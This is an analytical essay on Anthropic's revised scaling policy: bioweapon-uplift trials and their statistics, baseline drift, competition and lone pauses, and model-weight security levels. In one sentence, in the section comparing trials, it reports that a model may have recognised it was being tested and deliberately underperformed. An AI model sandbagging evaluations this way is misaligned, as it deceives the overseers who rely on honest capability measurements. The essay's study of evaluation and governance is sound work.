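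Nobody can observe how the same person would do with and without the model, because someone who has done a task with its help has learned from it and cannot then attempt the task as if they had not. Researchers instead randomly assign people to work with or without the model, and use the second group's success rate to estimate how the first would have done without it. The result is an average for the people in the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that evaluators should report uplift separately for each kind of user. A lone attacker mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can combine those gains with skills and equipment it already has. A state programme may gain little relative to what it could already do, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

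The second term also changes over time. When Anthropic gave search engines and textbooks as its baseline in 2023, search engines mostly returned links. Many now put an AI-written answer above the links, and anyone can download capable open-weight models. If a trial lets the comparison group use whatever tools people ordinarily use, the baseline rises as those tools improve. This baseline drift lowers the measured uplift of an unchanged model.

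An illustrative calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that wrongly reports one 5% of the time. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the two error rates. With a 5% baseline and 10% with the model, they need about 430 people per group. Now suppose the comparison group may use an existing AI model and 9% of them succeed. The same trial needs about 13,500 people per group. The new model has not changed, and its users still succeed 10% of the time, but its uplift has fallen from five points to one. If a framework had set its threshold at three points, the model would be over it in the first trial and under it in the second.

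### The laboratory trial

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results remained ambiguous. It did not name the trial, which was very probably the one Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank Anthropic staff for helping to design and run it, but the funders they list are the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and two philanthropic organisations.

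Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate and used no dangerous pathogens. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers.

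The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their other results weakly suggest a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. After seeing the main result, the researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that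 AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

This is weak evidence about whether the models had crossed Anthropic's threshold of significant help for people with basic technical training. The participants roughly fit that description, since most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. But the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon with the models' help. The trial was also too small to rule out that the models gave important help.

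The result also dated quickly. Two newer models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published almost six months after it ended. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a planning step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Lack of manual skill may therefore have held people back less than it first appeared, although some of those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway.

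Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models in the 2025 trial had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. A developer that used the trial to judge its 2026 models would have been relying partly on errors that newer models had stopped making.

### Other trials, other answers

A trial with models of the same period gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it, though the experts had only 15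 to 30 minutes per question.

This trial can show that models help novices find and use specialist knowledge, but not what those novices could then do in a laboratory, because it included no laboratory work. It may also understate what a skilled user could get from the models, since the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

One set of problems in the trial shows how the baseline can affect measured uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key published paper on the subject, and the groups scored similarly, 58% without AI and 53% with it. They suspect that providing the paper removed most of what the models would otherwise have contributed. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

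In both trials the comparison group worked without AI, and the models tested overlapped, including Claude Opus 4. The trials differed mainly in the task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a general pattern in which uplift in finding information is already large, while uplift across the full chain of steps to a weapon is low and uncertain, and does not rise steadily from one model to the next. Its estimates dip at Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because the model recognised that it was in a trial and underperformed. If a threshold were tied to that measure, a model could be above it while its stronger successor was below it.

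A preset rule is still possible. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe one that Amazon applied to a model before release. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The comparison group had a traditional search engine. The researchers had defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range on some measure. The improvement had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

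The model met this standard only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added targeted training and content filters and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the limits. The if-then commitment worked much as the designers of such commitments intended in 2023, with uplift rather than a benchmark score as the trigger.

The rule still has weaknesses. People who revised their plans had a second day to do so, and nobody in the comparison group got a second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The experts also graded plans that nobody carried out or could have been allowed to carry out. Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate the scoring and the limits as baseline capabilities improve. A company could fix such a line before it tests a particular model, but would probably have to redraw it for later ones.

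### From a task to the world

Even a precise figure for uplift would not say how much risk a model adds. In a simple version, the expected number of additional attacks per year is

N × u × r × (1 − d)

where N is the number of people who try, u is the uplift on the task, r is the chance that someone who completes the task also completes the remaining steps, and d is the chance that somebody detects and stops them.

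Suppose, for illustration, that uplift is five percentage points, the chance of completing the remaining steps is 10%, and the chance of being stopped is 50%. The model then adds an average of one attack every four years if 100 people try each year, but one every 200 years if only two do. The uplift is the same, and no uplift trial measures how many people would try.

The real calculation is harder because a model can change every term in it. The model might draw in people who would otherwise not have tried, or help attackers with later steps and with avoiding the police. It might also make attackers easier to catch if they discuss their plans with it and its developer monitors its use.

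Amazon's study tried to address some of this by asking experts in terrorism and security to judge how likely each plan was to escape detection and succeed. For biological plans made with the model, the lower of the expert panels' average estimates put the chance of delivering the weapon at 7% and the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%. For radiological plans the figures were 23% and 21%. These are informed guesses, and specialists disagree about the underlying barriers. Many people are reassured by the obstacle that a lack of hands-on laboratory experience presents. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on it in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, because they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, help with the earlier steps matters more than the wet-lab trial alone would suggest.

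The frameworks concern disasters that could kill thousands of people, so even a very small uplift could be unacceptable. With 100 people trying each year and the other assumptions unchanged, an uplift of one percentage point adds an attack every 20 years. But detecting a one-point uplift on a baseline of 9% would take about 13,500 people per group, or 27,000 in all. The wet-lab trial, the largest of its kind, had 153. A developer that waits for a statistically clear result may therefore be setting its line well above the level of risk it would accept. If it sets the line lower, no practical trial could determine whether a model has crossed it.

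### Who chooses the baseline

A sceptic can fairly object that companies have discretion over the baseline and can shrink any model's uplift by choosing a strong enough one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much depends on that choice. Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. That was 30 points above the reference score for human experts, but only 0.3 points above the next-best open model.

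Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 novices tried to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open model, but no group worked without AI. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one participant in the Kimi group earned about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledged that the trial was too small for a statistically significant result, but concluded that neither model materially helped novices.

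The low scores give that conclusion some support, since uplift cannot exceed the success rate with the model. But each group had only ten people, and the trial could not measure how much either model added to ordinary tools because no group worked without AI. Reflection judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". That could be true even if open models as a group had made an attack considerably easier.

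The problem grows when developers repeat the comparison. If ten models are released in turn, and each raises novices' success rate by one percentage point over the previous model, the rate climbs from 5% to 15%. Yet every developer can correctly report an uplift of one point, which is too small for a practical trial to detect. Only a comparison with the original baseline would show that the chance of success had tripled. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes measuring the risk a model adds to a baseline as generally sensible, but reports that some companies have recently started using competitors' models as that baseline.

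A developer can avoid this drift by fixing the baseline in advance, and at least one has. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI defined the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons as meaningful help to novices relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. For AI self-improvement, the baseline was what its researchers could do in 2024. In 2023, Anthropic left other companies' language models out of its baseline for a similar reason, though it did not name a year. Under rules like these, a rival's release does not make a model look less dangerous.

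It is easier to name a baseline year in a policy than to recreate its conditions in a trial. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Researchers also cannot remove AI-written text from every website or undo what participants have already learned from chatbots. OpenAI's wording puts no number on "meaningful", so it fixes the baseline year but not the amount of uplift that would cross the line.

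The threshold will also stop distinguishing between models as they improve, because nearly all of them will give meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. As with false alarms, this matters far more if crossing the threshold means a pause than if it means keeping filters in place.

OpenAI uses the fixed 2021 baseline to determine whether a model needs safeguards, but when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether those safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from other developers' models that have already crossed the threshold. A comparison with 2021 shows how much AI as a whole has changed what a novice can do, while a comparison with today's tools shows what withholding one more model would achieve. A government writing rules for every developer has good reason to care about the first comparison. A company deciding whether to stop alone will be drawn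 to the second, and better testing cannot settle which one it should use.

The difficulty of setting a fixed line for uplift is therefore a good reason to distrust a single numerical threshold meant to last for years, but a weaker reason to give up fixed wording altogether.

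## The explanation from competition

Anthropic itself named competition as a reason for version 3.0. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

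Neither remark establishes why competition mattered to Anthropic. The company may have believed that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will take the lead and the world will be more dangerous. Or it may have loosened its commitments because delay would reduce its revenue and investment and weaken its market position. Either motive would lead a company to drop a promise to pause alone.

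### The argument against stopping alone

In version 3.0, Anthropic attributed its new approach to a collective action problem, in which no developer can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. It argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers. In its view, if one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

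Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to stay in front because he thinks the leading company is best able to push others to adopt responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as a "Race to the Top", in which a company wins recruits and customers by adopting a responsible practice, which pushes other companies to copy it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

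Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without action by regulators. But both men run companies that would lose money by slowing down, so their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is right.

### The commercial reading

Some critics point to the financial interests of the policy's defenders. In online discussions of Holden Karnofsky's post defending version 3.0, one commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the conflict of interest. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public, and so did Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The conflict is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not show that they are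 wrong.

Others see the revision as a message to customers and investors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she calls the revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Press accounts mostly leave the underlying motive unclear. GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment* reports that the company softened its policy to stay competitive with other labs, but it might want to do so for profit, influence over safety, or both.

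Very large sums are at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day and closer to $1 trillion soon afterwards. By October it had also made deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. A company with obligations that large needs a steady supply of models to sell.

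Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. His experience at both companies gives his judgment some weight, but he was describing their general priorities, not the decision to rewrite the policy.

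The most prominent version of the charge came on 18 November, the day before trading began. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its interests. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement cited the February revision and the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. The Center also said that Anthropic was presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

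The signatories include safety researchers, mathematicians, legal scholars and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some of them run or helped to found other AI companies. Such a varied group is unlikely to share one hidden interest, but few of them were in a position to know why Anthropic's leaders acted as they did. "Quietly" is also a poor description of how Anthropic acted in February, when it published an announcement, a change log and its reasons. The word better fits July, when the company raised the threshold for automated research and so narrowed its remaining promises to delay.

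### What a lone pause would have to achieve

An example with invented numbers shows what the public-spirited argument depends on. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if every developer proceeds. It rises to 11% if one careful developer pauses alone, because less careful ones take the lead, and falls to 4% if all of them slow down. Let p be the chance that a pause by the careful developer brings the others along. If it pauses, the expected risk in per cent is

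4p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 7p

This is below 10 only if p is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. A pause raises the expected risk to 10.65% if p is 5%, and lowers it to 8.9% if p is 30%. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is, and on every other figure in the example, can still disagree about the pause because they disagree about p.

Karnofsky expects that rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, one that would probably help them raise money and recruit, and he evidently thinks they are unlikely to pause too. For the same reason, he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every party would prefer joint restraint to a race and lacks only a way to trust the others. He also thinks that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He does not rule out a pause in some future situations, but doubts that anyone could define the right ones in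 advance.

His point about the leader adds a term to the calculation. Suppose a developer that keeps going has a chance, q, of persuading everyone to slow down. Its expected risk is then 10 − 6q, and pausing is better only if p is greater than (1 + 6q)/7. If q is 10%, a pause needs about a 23% chance of getting the others to follow. Anyone who believes in the Race to the Top will therefore need a higher p to justify a pause than the first calculation gave.

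Critics reply that Anthropic partly determines these chances. One commenter complained that the company treats political will as outside its control, when its leaders could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down. If governments and rivals believe him about pausing, p falls.

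The extra percentage point of risk from a lone pause is also disputable, because it assumes that the careful developer would stay more careful than its rivals while keeping up with them. Another critic objected that caution depends on how a company behaves, so a company that matches a reckless rival's pace becomes less cautious by doing so. If it ended up taking the same risks as the others, its absence would make little difference. If a lone pause raised the risk to only 10.2%, a 4% chance of getting the others to pause too would justify it, but if the risk rose to 13%, the pause would need a one-in-three chance.

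No developer has published an estimate of p. Anthropic's argument is coherent and, on plausible numbers, correct, but the company has asserted the crucial number without showing how it arrived at it.

### How the clauses about rivals changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, but only in consultation with governments. The example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI could help with the defence. An ordinary commercial rival with a better product and weaker safeguards would not have come close to meeting this test.

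METR suggested a broader escape clause in 2023. A developer could continue if it judged the risk from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened its clause to say that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

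OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements. It first had to confirm that this had happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition sets a low minimum, because OpenAI has to do less to meet it when the other developer's safeguards are weaker.

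Under the clauses in force before version 3.0, Anthropic would stop unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to continue. Version 3.0 requires it to stop only if it knows that it has a clear lead or that all its relevant competitors can show they have catastrophic risk under control. When Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, the default is therefore now to continue rather than to wait.

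Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The requirement for strong evidence about every competitor is especially hard to meet. If there were three competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all three only 34% of the time, even if all three were careful.

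Anthropic also committed to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising Time, reported that the new policy commits the company to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts, which is considerably stronger than the policy's actual wording.

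Karnofsky describes these provisions as signals of intent with small benefits and small drawbacks, not as a solution to the coordination problem. He opposed a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that rivals were being careless, because it might force a very costly pause that nobody thought was good for the company or the world.

### Marginal risk as a justification

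The 2024 clause and the introduction to version 3.0 both make the marginal-risk argument that withholding one more model achieves little if other models already create a danger. This can be true of one company's decision, but the argument becomes a problem when several companies use it at once.

Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, an attacker needs only one of them, and the models together create a 5% chance of a catastrophe. If either developer withdrew its model, the attacker would use the other and the chance would stay at 5%. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, even though the two models together account for all of it. Only a rule that applies to both developers, or an agreement between them, would remove the risk.

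Anthropic's policy partly addresses this objection. In its Risk Reports, the company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk other developers' models already pose. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and proceeds partly because its own models add little to it, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties preserve much of the public admission that the 2024 clause required, but they do not stop the company from proceeding with a model that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are willing to approve.

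### Was the promise ever binding?

Karnofsky ranks the reasons for the revision differently from the policy he helped write. He attributes it primarily to lessons learned from design flaws. He says it was not prompted by a recent discovery that strong regulation was unlikely, or by a belief that current models had become highly dangerous. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025.

But the design flaws Karnofsky describes were flaws partly because of competition. One was that the policy set safety goals Anthropic could not reach in time, including security against state attackers. Missing them would have required a pause, which Karnofsky thought would be a mistake because rivals would carry on. If every developer had faced the same requirement, an unreachable goal would have been much less of a flaw. His explanation therefore adds detail to the public-spirited version without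 replacing it.

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. One said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise to pause. These accounts come from critics, and Karnofsky questioned how many specific examples existed. But he accepted that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Williams and Freund likewise note that the old policy presented some of the current industry recommendations as unilateral commitments.

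Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said so. Another defender of the revision distinguished changing a policy from violating it, which would mean something like relying on marginal risk without the required approvals, or failing to delay when Anthropic was in the lead. The distinction is procedurally correct, but one critic pointed out that if leaders can rewrite a promise whenever they disagree with it, the company will pause only if they want it to.

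The old promise had some force. Changing it took Karnofsky about a year and required board approval. The pressure he felt when assessing models against the higher thresholds also suggests that at least some people took the promise seriously. Yet he wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause for a significant time because of such a policy. Both can be true if openly breaking the promise would have been embarrassing enough to affect people's work but not enough to stop the company.

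Anthropic could have kept the promise until it needed to use the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable option, but he feared that a last-minute exemption would teach other developers to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone into action, and he did not want staff to work under two incompatible plans. A commercially minded company would have had another reason to avoid the clause, since using it meant telling customers and investors that its models were part of a serious danger to the world.

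In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes or paraphrases at length a commenter who separates the two complaints. The commenter holds that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable promise but should still answer for breaking it. That position is compatible with either motive, because a company can break a promise for good reasons and still have gained from people's trust in that promise.

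### Telling the two versions apart

Both versions of the explanation predict the revised text, so the text cannot show which motive was at work. The versions differ when a safety measure would cost a company money without making it lose the lead. A public-spirited company should often accept that cost, while a commercial one should do so only when it expects something in return, such as a better reputation.

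Amodei offered evidence of this kind in his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the changes to the policy as necessary flexibility and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially, including strict filters on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US Department of Defense. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks that other considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several of these cases. Amodei also chose the examples himself, and he acknowledged that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

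The clash with the Pentagon is informative because it peaked in the same week as version 3.0 was released. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance or to operate weapons, and a $200 million contract was at risk. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) presents the company as under pressure from the government and its rivals, though a source told reporters that the timing of the new policy was unrelated to the dispute. A company that only wanted revenue would probably have given way. However, $200 million is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size, and AI researchers publicly praised its stand.

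Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when it had strong reasons to show investors growth. This counts against the crudest version of the commercial explanation. It is weaker evidence against the argument about rivals, because a company can give up sales and still keep its technical lead by training and using stronger models internally.

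Internal records would be better evidence than any of these decisions. Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously, and their briefing papers could show whether they considered how rivals and governments would respond to a pause, or mainly how it would affect revenue and fundraising. In the worked example, the two motives lead to different decisions only when the chance that a pause would lead others to pause too is above the break-even point. An honest estimate well below 14% would therefore support the public-spirited version of the explanation. The commercial version would look much stronger if nobody at Anthropic made an estimate, or if leaders received a high one and approved version 3.0 anyway.

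Even those records might not clearly separate the motives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that it can build AI carefully and "succeed commercially". On that theory, revenue pays for computing power, computing power keeps Anthropic at the frontier, and that position gives it influence over safety. Almost any profitable decision can then count as public-spirited, including one that a purely commercial company would have made.

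The two versions differ most clearly when Anthropic has a large lead. It can then slow down without letting a less careful developer take the lead, so only the commercial reason to continue remains. Anthropic has promised to delay in that situation if it cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, but it decides for itself whether its lead is significant and whether its model is capable enough for the promise to apply.

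## The explanation from safeguards no company could deliver alone

Holden Karnofsky's main explanation is a flaw in how Anthropic designed its old policy. The company required the safeguards that would make each level of capability safe, without first establishing that it could put them in place in time. It could do so for the lower thresholds, but the higher ones called for protecting a model's weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps for preventing misuse by states as well. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could have had the safeguards ready by then only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same.

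### What the higher levels would have taken

The feasibility argument relies heavily on a study of model-weight security by RAND (2024), which interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND defined five security levels. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target. SL3 to SL5 are much more demanding.

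| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | 2 | Few people with access to the weights; software that makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise | 8 | A network with no outside connection; protection equal to that for top-secret material |

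RAND concluded that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted this finding when it announced version 3.0.

The quotation is weaker evidence than it seems. Williams and Freund equate the old policy's ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level below the one in the quotation, and Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 to the industry. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, but did not call it impossible. One important component, hardware that protects the weights while a model is running, was not ready for production in mid-2024. The experts also disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

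Companies are still short of even SL4. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies on security, estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few were starting on SL4. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for withstanding an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would need shielded buildings and AI chips with security features that take years to design. They might also need government help to vet staff.

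*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments can provide some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. It adds that companies have too little reason to pay for the rest, because each layer costs more than the last while much of the benefit goes to society. A rich company could choose to pay for the rest anyway, but it would still need government help, even if it had no rivals.

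The problem was known before 2026. Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the first policy that it would probably find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to deliver alone, and hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. Karnofsky had also doubted that a company could protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon, but he thought work was still worth starting and that companies would eventually "figure something out".

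Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote under Karnofsky's post that he had repeatedly predicted Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security terms before it had to meet them. He said employees told him that the company was on track and was ready to pause if it failed. By his account, some people outside Anthropic then made plans that assumed China would be unable to steal the most powerful models. Infeasibility explains why Anthropic could not keep the promise without a long pause, but not why it waited to say so until 2026, when the thresholds were close and the hoped-for government help had not arrived.

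### The price of declaring a crossing

If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means pausing for a year or more, everyone who assesses the model has a reason to find that it has not. Karnofsky says that declaring either of two higher thresholds crossed, one for weapons and one for AI research, could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. The pressure he describes extended to judgments about safeguards, because concluding that they were on track to be strong enough would also avoid a pause.

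A simple model shows how this could change the company's findings. Suppose a company declares a crossing only when

p × 40 > c

where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, 40 is the harm the company thinks a declaration would avert if it has, and c is the cost of declaring. If declaring means switching on some filters, c might be 1, and the company declares once p exceeds 2.5%. If it means a long pause, c might be 20, and p must exceed 50%. A model with a 30% chance of having crossed would be over the line in the first case and under it in the second, although the evidence is the same.

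Outsiders learn much less from a finding of "not crossed" when declaring a threshold crossed would heavily burden the company, even though nobody in this example lies or misreads a test. They can infer that the company puts the probability of a crossing at 2.5% or lower when the burden is light, but only that it is no higher than 50% when the burden is heavy.

Karnofsky's doubts about the public benefit make the problem worse. If the company thinks a lone pause would mostly look like a false alarm, it will also expect a declaration to avert less harm. If its estimate of that harm falls from 40 to 25 while the downside of declaring stays at 20, the required probability rises to 80%. If the estimate falls to 20 or below, the company never declares.

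Anthropic's rules did not allow this kind of weighing, but the cost could still influence executives when they judged whether the argument for a model was good enough.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He advised on the policy and worked on it full-time from January 2025, so he knew the decisions well but also had a stake in defending them. His admission that the pressure existed is more persuasive than his assurance that nobody gave in to it, because the admission reflects badly on a process he helped run. But the admission also supports the change he wanted, so it was partly in his interest.

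The only outside check covers the period after Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause, so it cannot show whether the company's earlier judgments were reasonable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing it had much smaller consequences by then, which suggests that ambiguous evidence can delay a company from declaring a threshold crossed even without the threat of a general pause.

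According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment concerned a single model and the filing concerned the company's research as a whole.

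As the incentive argument would lead us to expect, once declaring a crossing became less burdensome, Anthropic declared one before any released model had clearly met the threshold. But AI had also improved a great deal since February, and a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose a crossing to investors, so we can't tell from one declaration which change mattered most.

The declaration also makes it possible to estimate how long a pause for security might last. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required at least ASL-4 security at the nearest equivalent threshold. If a company needed SL5 and could get it only on the task force's schedule, a pause starting in November 2026 would last at least a year and perhaps three. A pause to reach SL4 might be shorter, but neither RAND nor Anthropic gives a date for reaching that level.

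### Hard targets and unreachable ones

Karnofsky cites ASL-3 as evidence that the old policy sometimes worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard for public use, Anthropic had to make its models resistant to jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) by people seeking help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers prioritized better classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

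Much of the work was organisational. One team had to build the classifiers into the systems customers use, while others had to keep the classifiers cheap and fast, handle complaints about blocked requests that were harmless, and decide which customers could have exemptions. Anthropic also had to make sure partners offering its models on their own platforms ran the same defences. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something much like the policy.

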